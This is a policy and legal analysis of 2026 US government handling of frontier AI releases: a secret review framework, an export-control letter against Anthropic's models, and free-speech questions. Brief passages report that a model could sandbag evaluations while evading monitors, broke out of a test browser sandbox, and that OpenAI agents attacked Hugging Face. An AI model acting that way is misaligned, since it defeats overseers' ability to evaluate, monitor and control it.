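Whether officials treated similar models consistently depends on the criteria used to compare them. Quartz (2026) reported that both OpenAI and the administration saw GPT-5.6 as on par with Mythos 5, so if capability was the criterion, the two models should have received the same response. An official could defend treating them differently because Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model, had a known jailbreak and was already in public hands, while neither was true of GPT-5.6. That distinction is reasonable, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell whether officials drew it at the time.

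### The framework of August 2026

The June order required a voluntary review framework by August 1. On August 3 a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not describe its contents, but officials went over it with companies the next day.

Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. They said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

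If this is accurate, a developer can't know, when it starts training a model, whether the framework will cover it. "State of the art" is a comparison with other companies' models, so a competitor's launch could mean the framework no longer covers a model. "National security risk" could extend beyond hacking to biology or military planning, although the order told agencies to test only cyber capabilities. It is also unclear how this definition relates to the classified threshold that the order told agencies to set.

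#### The exclusion of open models

The same people said that the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. The argument from irreversibility would suggest the opposite, since nobody can recall published weights. One practical reason for the exclusion is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme can't do much about those. But the exclusion would also let an American company avoid review by publishing its weights, although the company would give up control of the model and probably much of the revenue.

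The exclusion of open-weight models from voluntary testing may not last. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites two people at the August 4 meeting who said officials would not ask for voluntary tests of these models for now.

#### The 30-day review

Axios's sources also described how the government would handle a model during the review, which could last up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. The rules would limit which employees could use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who had access. These rules address a developer's fear that a government reviewer might leak or steal its most valuable product.

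Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result, because a developer can change an early version a lot before launch. But the developer learns of any objection only after it has spent most of the model's budget and perhaps promised customers a release date.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after the briefing, companies still did not know how to begin a review, how long one would take, what the government hoped to learn or who would have access to the models. It was also unclear who the "trusted partners" would be, or whether a foreign government could become one.

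#### Who has seen it

Accounts differ on what the leading companies saw before August 4. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports may be right if the final text differed from the draft. Yicai reported that more than ten companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, attended the briefing.

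Companies that were not invited have no official account of the rules. Semafor pointed out that they might have to decide whether to opt in to a review without having read its terms. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller labs had complained and that critics worried the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House had no plan to publish the framework. The June order classifies the cyber benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged this, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

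People with very different politics objected. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the briefing to ask how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

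According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There has been no sign of publication since, and officials haven't announced any changes to the text. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's criticism of the arrangement, so the two pieces aren't independent judgements.

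For participating companies, the framework is still an improvement on what happened in June, because a developer that goes through a review before launch is less likely to lose a product three days after it. Outsiders can't read the criteria, compare one company's treatment with another's or check the government's reasons, so as far as they can tell, the framework does nothing to meet the other tests.

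The government's test results may also have become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. The scope of the instruction is unclear, since CAISI published results for two Chinese open-weight models in July.

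### Three meanings of precedent

Critics often call the June interventions a precedent, which may mean any of three things. A precedent can be a court ruling, which can bind other courts in later cases. It can be an agency's practice, which isn't binding in the same way but which later officials tend to repeat. It can also be an example that changes what companies expect, even if no official repeats it.

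Anthropic and the government settled their dispute over the June 12 letter between themselves, so no court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. But Lutnick did cite a statute, so a developer can't infer from the essay what would happen if it challenged a similar letter.

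The letter is also a weak guide to agency practice because one case does not establish a pattern. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes it as the first known use of export-control powers of its kind. While BIS explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for other companies to study, the Atlantic Council points out that Anthropic's settlement was private and left the next company without clear guidance. Officials who wanted to follow the settlement consistently would also have trouble saying what it required.

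Informal requests come closer to a practice, and they began before June. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that in the spring Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos Preview and the White House refused. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear what power the White House had to stop it. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June and reviewed another OpenAI model over the summer. Each time, the company did what officials wanted without a formal order.

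Neil Chilson, who later criticised the Fable 5 takedown, warned after the spring refusal that arbitrary and informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. Mowshowitz agreed and added that companies can't plan around such decisions. Unlike Chilson, he thought a formal review of the most powerful models was probably necessary, and he complained that the government had prepared so little for one.

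The most important effect is probably on developers' expectations. The Center for American Progress calls the action against Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". The threat can work even if companies think another letter is unlikely, as long as they think refusing a request might bring one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company could not realistically refuse once the White House decided that its model posed a national security risk.

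### Releases since August

Later releases are the best evidence of whether June set a pattern, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best documented of them. On August 7, three days after the framework briefing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. In early September, Altman confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it."

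On September 3 OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company kept the model's most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, including the US government, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials' responses to GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are surprising if capability alone decides how they treat a model. In June the government asked OpenAI to hold back Sol, which OpenAI placed below its own Critical level for cyber risk. There is no public sign that officials asked OpenAI to delay the general release of Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it, which Sol had not managed.

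Several explanations are possible. Officials may have finished their tests before launch this time, leaving no reason to ask for a limited preview afterwards. Astra also had stronger safeguards, refusing 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. And OpenAI had already restricted the abilities that would most have worried the government. Any of these would fit the view that officials care about how much of a model's ability the public can access. But the administration hasn't said what its review of Astra found, so competitors can't tell which of these conditions they would have to match.

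OpenAI may have had reasons for caution other than fear of the government. Its safety policy, first published in 2023, already required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview in April, before any official asked it to. Because both companies might have held models back anyway, their caution is weak evidence of the June intervention's effect.

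Anthropic's later releases again paired a filtered public model with a restricted one. On September 1 it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The technology site tbreak reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also made Fable 5.1's filters less intrusive, which could mean roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Less than three months earlier, a gap in those filters had led to a shutdown. Anthropic may have shown officials the change beforehand, as its June promises suggest it should have, but the Axios report does not mention a government review or hold.

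In November, Anthropic offered Fable 5.2 to all users and let organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2 through its own verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In June, access to Mythos 5 had depended on a list attached to a letter from Lutnick. An application process that companies can read about is more predictable, though the announcement leaves open whether officials have any say in who gets access.

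Google has also reserved one model version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the three companies independently decided to withhold their most capable cyber systems from general release. They may have decided separately, but all three were dealing with the same government and had seen what happened to Fable 5.

It is less clear how officials handled GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Customers can use all three, but that doesn't show whether the government reviewed them first, because a developer can go through a confidential review without announcing it. Since August, review before release has continued for at least one major model, and no known order like the one of June 12 has applied to Astra or Fable 5.1. Two companies' releases over a few months are too little evidence that officials now follow a settled rule.

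### Whether the requirements should stay secret

On June 26, the day GPT-5.6 launched in limited preview, Dean Ball wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he said he meant this literally. He thought even the administration didn't know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a Mythos-level model.

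The White House would reject the premise, since it maintains that companies need no permission and so have no licence to get. But Lutnick wrote in a letter that same day that Anthropic had "appropriate safeguards" in place for some partners, which implies some kind of standard. Ball's charge has also become less accurate since August, because the leading companies have now seen a framework and know more about how to enter a review. It is still unknown what standard a model must meet to complete a review without being restricted, and the framework's reported contents don't specify one.

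The administration has not explained its secrecy in detail, but there are serious reasons to keep at least part of the system secret. Foreign governments could learn from a published cyber threshold what American officials consider dangerous. Publishing the test tasks might reveal weaknesses in systems that the government wants to protect. Developers who had seen the test could also train a model to do badly on those tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

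After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that some of the software flaws used in the benchmark might have appeared in the model's training data, so it built a private test from 20 newer flaws. A classified set of tasks avoids this problem as long as it stays secret.

Secrecy gives less protection against deliberate underperformance, because a model can fail most of the difficult tasks without knowing the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could do badly on evaluations on purpose without being caught.

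A secret threshold is also hardest to hide from the companies with the most reason to game it. Under the June order, a developer can ask whether a model will be covered. It could submit several versions of different strength and use the answers to estimate the threshold, provided its own tests rank the versions much as the classified tests do. If a version that scores 50 out of 100 is not covered and one that scores 75 is, the threshold lies between those scores. Four well-chosen submissions could narrow a 100-point range to about six points. A small developer that has never taken part in a review would have none of this information.

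The case for secrecy is strong for the test tasks, weaker for the score that triggers a review, and weakest for the procedure, because an adversary gains almost nothing from learning how much notice a developer gets or where it can appeal. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified, but it wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice developers get and how they can appeal.

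Officials could describe the threshold in words without publishing the score or the tasks. OpenAI already does this for its Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Experts can disagree about whether a particular model fits that description, but developers can read it before they start training. But OpenAI can change its policy, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls. A government definition would be more useful to developers if officials had to announce changes before applying them.

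## Whether export-control law covers access to a model

Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models. He was referring to export controls, the power behind the June 12 letter. Officials' informal requests to developers carry more weight if BIS has that power. But it is unclear whether a developer exports anything when a foreigner uses a model that stays on the developer's servers.

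### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US law on exporting dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export laws, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter covers commodities, software and technology. Technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as the process for making a chip.

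An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The code, the destination and the recipient help determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Most ordinary goods aren't on the list, and companies can usually ship them without a licence.

Other rules apply to any item under the regulations, listed or not, depending on who will use it or for what purpose. For example, nobody may knowingly supply such an item to Russian military intelligence without a licence. These rules are closer to conduct-based regulation because they depend on what the recipient is likely to do with the item, whereas the list resembles a capability-based rule because it depends largely on what the item can do.

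The June letter mixed the two approaches. It cited a rule about foreign military intelligence but restricted two named models for every foreign user. The Atlantic Council calls this a poor fit, because export controls usually target defined uses, such as developing a weapon.

The law treats a deemed export as an export to the recipient's home country, so releasing controlled technology to a German engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Germany. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents.

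Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Such letters often come before broader public rules. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

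### The statute on emerging technologies

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It sets out a process:

1. The president leads several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, in identifying such technologies.
2. The departments consider what other countries are developing, how controls might affect American development, and whether controls would actually limit the technology's spread.
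3. The process includes a period of public notice and comment.
4. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technologies identified.

The second step resembles an incremental-risk test, so Anthropic's argument that a Chinese open-weight model could find the same flaws would have been directly relevant.

The government's best evidence is that the section allows "interim controls", including "informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expected letters to individual companies. But the same sentence applies these controls to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires the interagency process and public comment.

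Lutnick's use of the section depends on what "interim" means. If it means before the departments have identified the technology, the secretary can act first and complete the process later, which would be useful in an emergency. If it means after they have identified the technology but before BIS has published detailed regulations, the secretary can skip only the last stage. The wording favours the second reading. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, which the law firm Akin Gump published in 2018 when the law was new, also describes the section as requiring a "regular order" interagency process.

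Commerce had done some of this work in November 2018, when it asked for public comments on possible emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. But asking about a whole field did not identify a particular technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that a congressional commission later criticised the department for failing to produce the lists.

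On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, why he could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The following month, two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced bills that would give officials an explicit power to stop a model.

Kessler responded in July that the letter needed no interagency review, S&P Global reported. That may be true of "is informed" letters in general, but section 4817 separately requires interagency work before anyone applies for a licence. Officials may have relied on classified evidence, as the section allows, but the comment period must be public. Unless they can point to an earlier identification that covers these models, section 4817 is a weak basis for the letter.

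### The rule on foreign military intelligence

The second authority, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, requires no public comment. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations. The Bureau must first find an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for military intelligence work in a listed group of countries, or by those countries' military intelligence services, or diverted to either.

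The regulations define a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or repairing certain military items, or incorporating something into them, in support of a military-intelligence service. Finding a flaw in a bank's software doesn't obviously qualify. But the rule also covers the services as users, whatever they do with the item. The government could therefore argue that it needed to show only a risk that, say, Russia's military intelligence agency would obtain the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing this.

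The letter's coverage of users in every country is harder to explain. A fear of Russian spies doesn't by itself explain why a lawyer in Toronto needs a licence. The government could answer that a spy can open an account through a front company anywhere and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. That is a good reason to require better checks on customers, but a weaker reason to restrict all foreigners. Under the rule, officials must also review applications with a "presumption of denial", so being able to apply for a licence may have been worth little.

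Both authorities also apply only if there is an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country.

### What a foreign user receives

Suppose the lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. The prompt travels to a server in Virginia, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. Four things might count as the export.

| Possible export | Who receives it | Difficulty for the government |
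|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff with direct access, or a data centre abroad | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Software that runs the model | Nobody outside the server | BIS has advised that using software remotely is not an export |
| Answers | Every user | Few answers contain controlled technology |
| Access to the model's abilities | Every user | The definition of export does not mention access |

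#### Weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic copied the weights to a data centre in Ireland to serve European customers, it would be sending an item abroad. But a lawyer using the model in Toronto never receives them. A control on weights alone would mostly affect a developer's own foreign staff, who Rozenshtein warns might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

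The deemed-export rule covers "technology" and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Like object code, weights are long strings of numbers that people can't usefully read. Showing them to a foreign engineer on staff in San Francisco would probably be an export if a court classed them as technology, but not if it classed them as something like object code.

#### Software

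In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations as long as the provider didn't export controlled software or technology, according to DeButts (2014). In 2014 a company asked about online stores whose customers use all of a program's features without downloading it, which is close to how people use a hosted model. Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) addressed this arrangement, and DeButts concluded that providers could offer such services abroad without export authorisation.

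Those opinions and another from 2011 were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS can change its position, but cloud companies had relied on this advice for years.

The general definition of a release supports the same conclusion. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release occurs only when a foreigner inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in an oral or written exchange. In a 2016 rule quoted by the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights or code.

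The government might reply that competitors can distill the model by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of slow, laborious extraction doesn't turn use into a release. It compares distillation to working backwards from object code to something like source code. Engineers can do this, yet BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending them object code is an export. But it also gives them a copy of the program, which access to a hosted model does not.

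A 2024 rule on software keys may help the government more. BIS applies the same controls to a key that lets someone use a program as to the program itself, and a login for a hosted model also lets a customer use a program. But the rule refers to the "initial export" of the software along with its key, so BIS was probably thinking of customers who already have a copy.

#### Answers

In the example, only the model's answer certainly reaches Toronto. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could be controlled technology, since the term covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. The control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities so that people can fix them. A working attack program might therefore be controlled, but a corrected contract would not.

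On this theory, Anthropic would need a licence only for certain answers. It could comply by blocking them, which Fable 5's filters were meant to do. A ban on all foreign access would make sense only if the filters were too weak to stop the controlled answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were. The letter also named the models but didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

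#### Published material

The regulations don't cover most software and technology that a company has published, meaning made available without restricting further distribution. They therefore mostly don't apply to open-weight models once the weights are public.

This exclusion is a plausible defense for Anthropic as well, according to Harvard Law Review. If access to a model reveals its technology, as the government claims, that suggests Anthropic published Fable 5's technology by offering access to the general public, even though it never published the weights. If access reveals nothing, there was no release to control. The government could still reply that Anthropic restricts how customers use and redistribute the model's answers. The exclusion doesn't help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

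Controls imposed under section 4817 also cannot cover material exempt under a separate law on emergency economic powers, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking this exemption, but it does limit controls imposed under section 4817. Whether a model or its answers qualify is unsettled.

### Encryption and the 2025 rule on weights

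In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so Americans generally needed a licence to send it abroad. In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export-control list, and in 2000 it greatly relaxed the controls. Programmers had challenged the rules as restrictions on speech, but Hoefer says the disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code.

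When officials wanted the encryption rules to cover the internet, they wrote a separate definition of export. Under that definition, posting certain encryption software where foreigners could download it counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions. For some products, the precautions included checking the internet addresses of computers requesting the software and making users confirm that they weren't acting for a government. The definition remains in the regulations, but it covers only encryption software, and the general definition of export has no equivalent language about making software available. Even the encryption rule is based on the assumption that someone abroad will receive a copy of the code.

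In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first export control on model weights, in a rule that also capped chip exports to many countries. It covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless those weights were public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the weights as technology, which would have supported treating a foreign engineer's access to them as a deemed export. But the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the rule did not control use of the model.

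The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The announcement didn't settle the rule's legal status. In June 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described the entry on weights as "currently not enforced", and Mayer Brown referred to a policy of non-enforcement. Thirteen months after the announcement, the administration used a private letter to impose a control on access that was broader than the published rule on weights, and Lutnick didn't cite that rule.

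### How a court might decide

The best argument for the government starts with the statute rather than the regulations. ECRA defines "export" as a term that *includes* sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so it could cover other kinds of export too. Congress wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile militaries, and a spy who can use a model through a website may have little need for its weights. If the law covered only copies, a developer could sell a foreign army access to a model that it couldn't legally sell as a download. Congress also expressly approved notices to individual companies, which suggests it wanted officials to be able to act quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues on similar practical grounds that officials should stop the possible export first and settle the technical dispute later.

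This argument would be stronger if BIS had first changed its regulations. The statute's definition of export is open-ended, but the general definition in the regulations doesn't mention remote use. BIS's introduction to the regulations explains that they show how far it has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends, so it may have an unused power to regulate access. But section 744.22(b) applies to exports as the regulations define them, and section 4817 directs the secretary to establish controls under those regulations.

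Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule, but the Supreme Court said in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that they should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it governs. A company that had followed the cloud opinions would have a good argument that a contrary reading was an unfair surprise.

ECRA's statement of policy also counts against such a broad order. It calls for controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the US economy and "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy. A court might hesitate to enforce such general language by itself, but the language supports a narrower reading of the secretary's powers.

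#### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from requiring a broad shift away from coal power. An opponent of the June letter could argue that deciding who may use the world's leading AI models is at least as important, and that ECRA never mentions hosted services.

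Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as targeting "mere usage". If use counts as an export, BIS could apply the same reasoning beyond the two models to many other cloud products, starting with security tools that find software flaws.

The government would answer that Congress gave it broad powers over exports, a traditional area of national security, and that the letter affected two products from one company for less than three weeks. A February 2026 Supreme Court ruling helps each side a little. The court held that the president couldn't impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. A court could likewise ask only whether remote use is an export. That seems the more promising route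 for a challenger, because judges wouldn't have to decide how important AI is.

#### The order's disclaimer

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter was the preclearance system that the June 2 executive order had disclaimed. This is fair as a political criticism, because ten days after promising a voluntary system, the administration required a licence that Anthropic couldn't realistically obtain before its service went down.

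The argument based on the order's disclaimer is legally weak because the order left departments' existing powers in place. The disclaimer doesn't remove any power ECRA gives over access to a model, and if ECRA gives none, the letter was unlawful regardless of the order.

### Congress's unfinished answer

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill's stated purpose is to provide for control of "remote access of items" under ECRA (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It went to the Senate's banking committee and was still there in August (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*).

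Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. The bill is reasonable evidence of what many House members believed, but courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law. Congress also sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. Supporters of this bill were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting time on advanced American chips, which is a different problem from a foreigner asking a model a question.

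Passing the bill would settle much of the dispute over access, but officials would still have to decide which models to control and for whom. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list for items it hasn't yet classified permanently. BIS used this category in January 2020 for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. Developers could compare their models with the published criteria, but a listing alone wouldn't make remote use of a model an export.

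The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a more precise rule for the danger Lutnick named. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) requires Americans to get a licence for specific activities that support certain foreign military intelligence services. The rule can cover an activity even when no item leaves the country, so it avoids much of the question of whether access to a model counts as an export. It would justify stopping Anthropic from serving Russian military intelligence, but not cutting off everyone in Canada.

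Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued over the June letter on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. No court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, whether weights count as technology, or whether section 4817 lets the secretary act before the interagency process is complete. Under current regulations, Anthropic would have had the better argument about ordinary users, and the government would have had a stronger argument about staff who could handle the weights.

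## Free speech, informal pressure and access to the courts

Even if export-control law covers access to a hosted model, officials must follow the Constitution when they apply it. A developer might object that the government is restricting speech, that officials disguised a threat as a request, or that they acted without giving it a fair hearing. The developer would also need a court that could hear the objection, and Congress has barred the usual way of challenging export decisions.

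### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it takes place, because it can keep the public from ever learning what the speaker wanted to say. A law against breaking into computers doesn't raise this problem, since it applies after the act and regardless of anyone's message.

A government may sometimes require a licence before expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set three conditions for such schemes:

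- The censor has to go to court and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and must only keep things as they are.
- The court has to decide promptly.

Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic met none of these conditions. He didn't go to court, the restriction lasted "until further notice", and it took a product off the market instead of keeping things as they were. But the conditions apply only if restricting a model restricts expression, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

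#### The code cases

The closest precedents concern ordinary software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a student. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that source code like his was expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the export licence requirement as a prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts couldn't review their decisions. The requirement came from the Export Administration Regulations, which Lutnick also used in June. However, the decision is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

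Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

The government's side fared better in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and a third appeals court upheld an order to take it down. The judges accepted that computer code can be speech but found that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to other programmers.

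#### Weights, algorithms, answers and releases

How these cases apply to AI depends on which part of a model the government is restricting. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a different answer for each part. They think requiring government approval before dangerous models are released could be good policy, and they want such a requirement to survive in court.

| What the government restricts | Does the First Amendment protect it? | Reason |
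|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probably not | They instruct a machine, and people can't read them |
| Training and inference algorithms | Probably | Engineers write, read and discuss them |
| A model's answers | Probably, as the speech of the person using the model | People use models to express themselves, and readers have a right to receive speech |
| Publication of AI research | Yes, though perhaps less for commercial research | It communicates ideas |
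| Release of a model | Perhaps, but a licensing scheme with safeguards like those in *Freedman* could be lawful | A licence is less severe than an outright ban |

Their view of weights depends partly on reading *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. The panel left that question open, and the judges in *Corley* didn't think the form of the code should decide the matter. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, so weights do convey information. For the hosted models of June 2026, though, the models' answers matter more because users never received the weights.

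Mark and Scher think secrecy orders for AI research would be the hardest to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw on that case for the test that publication must threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before a court can block it. They found only one case in which a court blocked publication of information that the law treats as secret from its creation. In that case, a federal judge stopped a magazine in 1979 from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

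Restrictions on releasing a model would face an easier test if courts considered them content-neutral. A content-neutral rule has to serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. A rule aimed at particular subjects must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that governments often fail. A rule based on whether a model can break into a computer looks fairly neutral, while a ban on answers that explain how to make a biological weapon depends on what the answers say.

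Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes pass even the harder test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher expect courts to find the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons similarly persuasive, but some judges might consider a loss of control over AI too speculative.

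#### Controlling what a model does

The strongest reply to a free-speech claim is that the government is restricting what a model does, not what it expresses. If a model hacks a bank, the bank's loss has nothing to do with the ideas in the model's output. Courts have often accepted this argument for other software. Mark and Scher cite an engineer indicted for exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software, who argued that code is speech but failed to get the indictment thrown out. Courts have also upheld limits on digital files for making untraceable guns.

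This reply would work well for a rule that limited only a model's hacking abilities, but less well for the June letter, which also covered Fable 5's help with essays, contracts and history questions. A judge might accept the security concern and still ask why blocking cybersecurity requests wouldn't have been enough.

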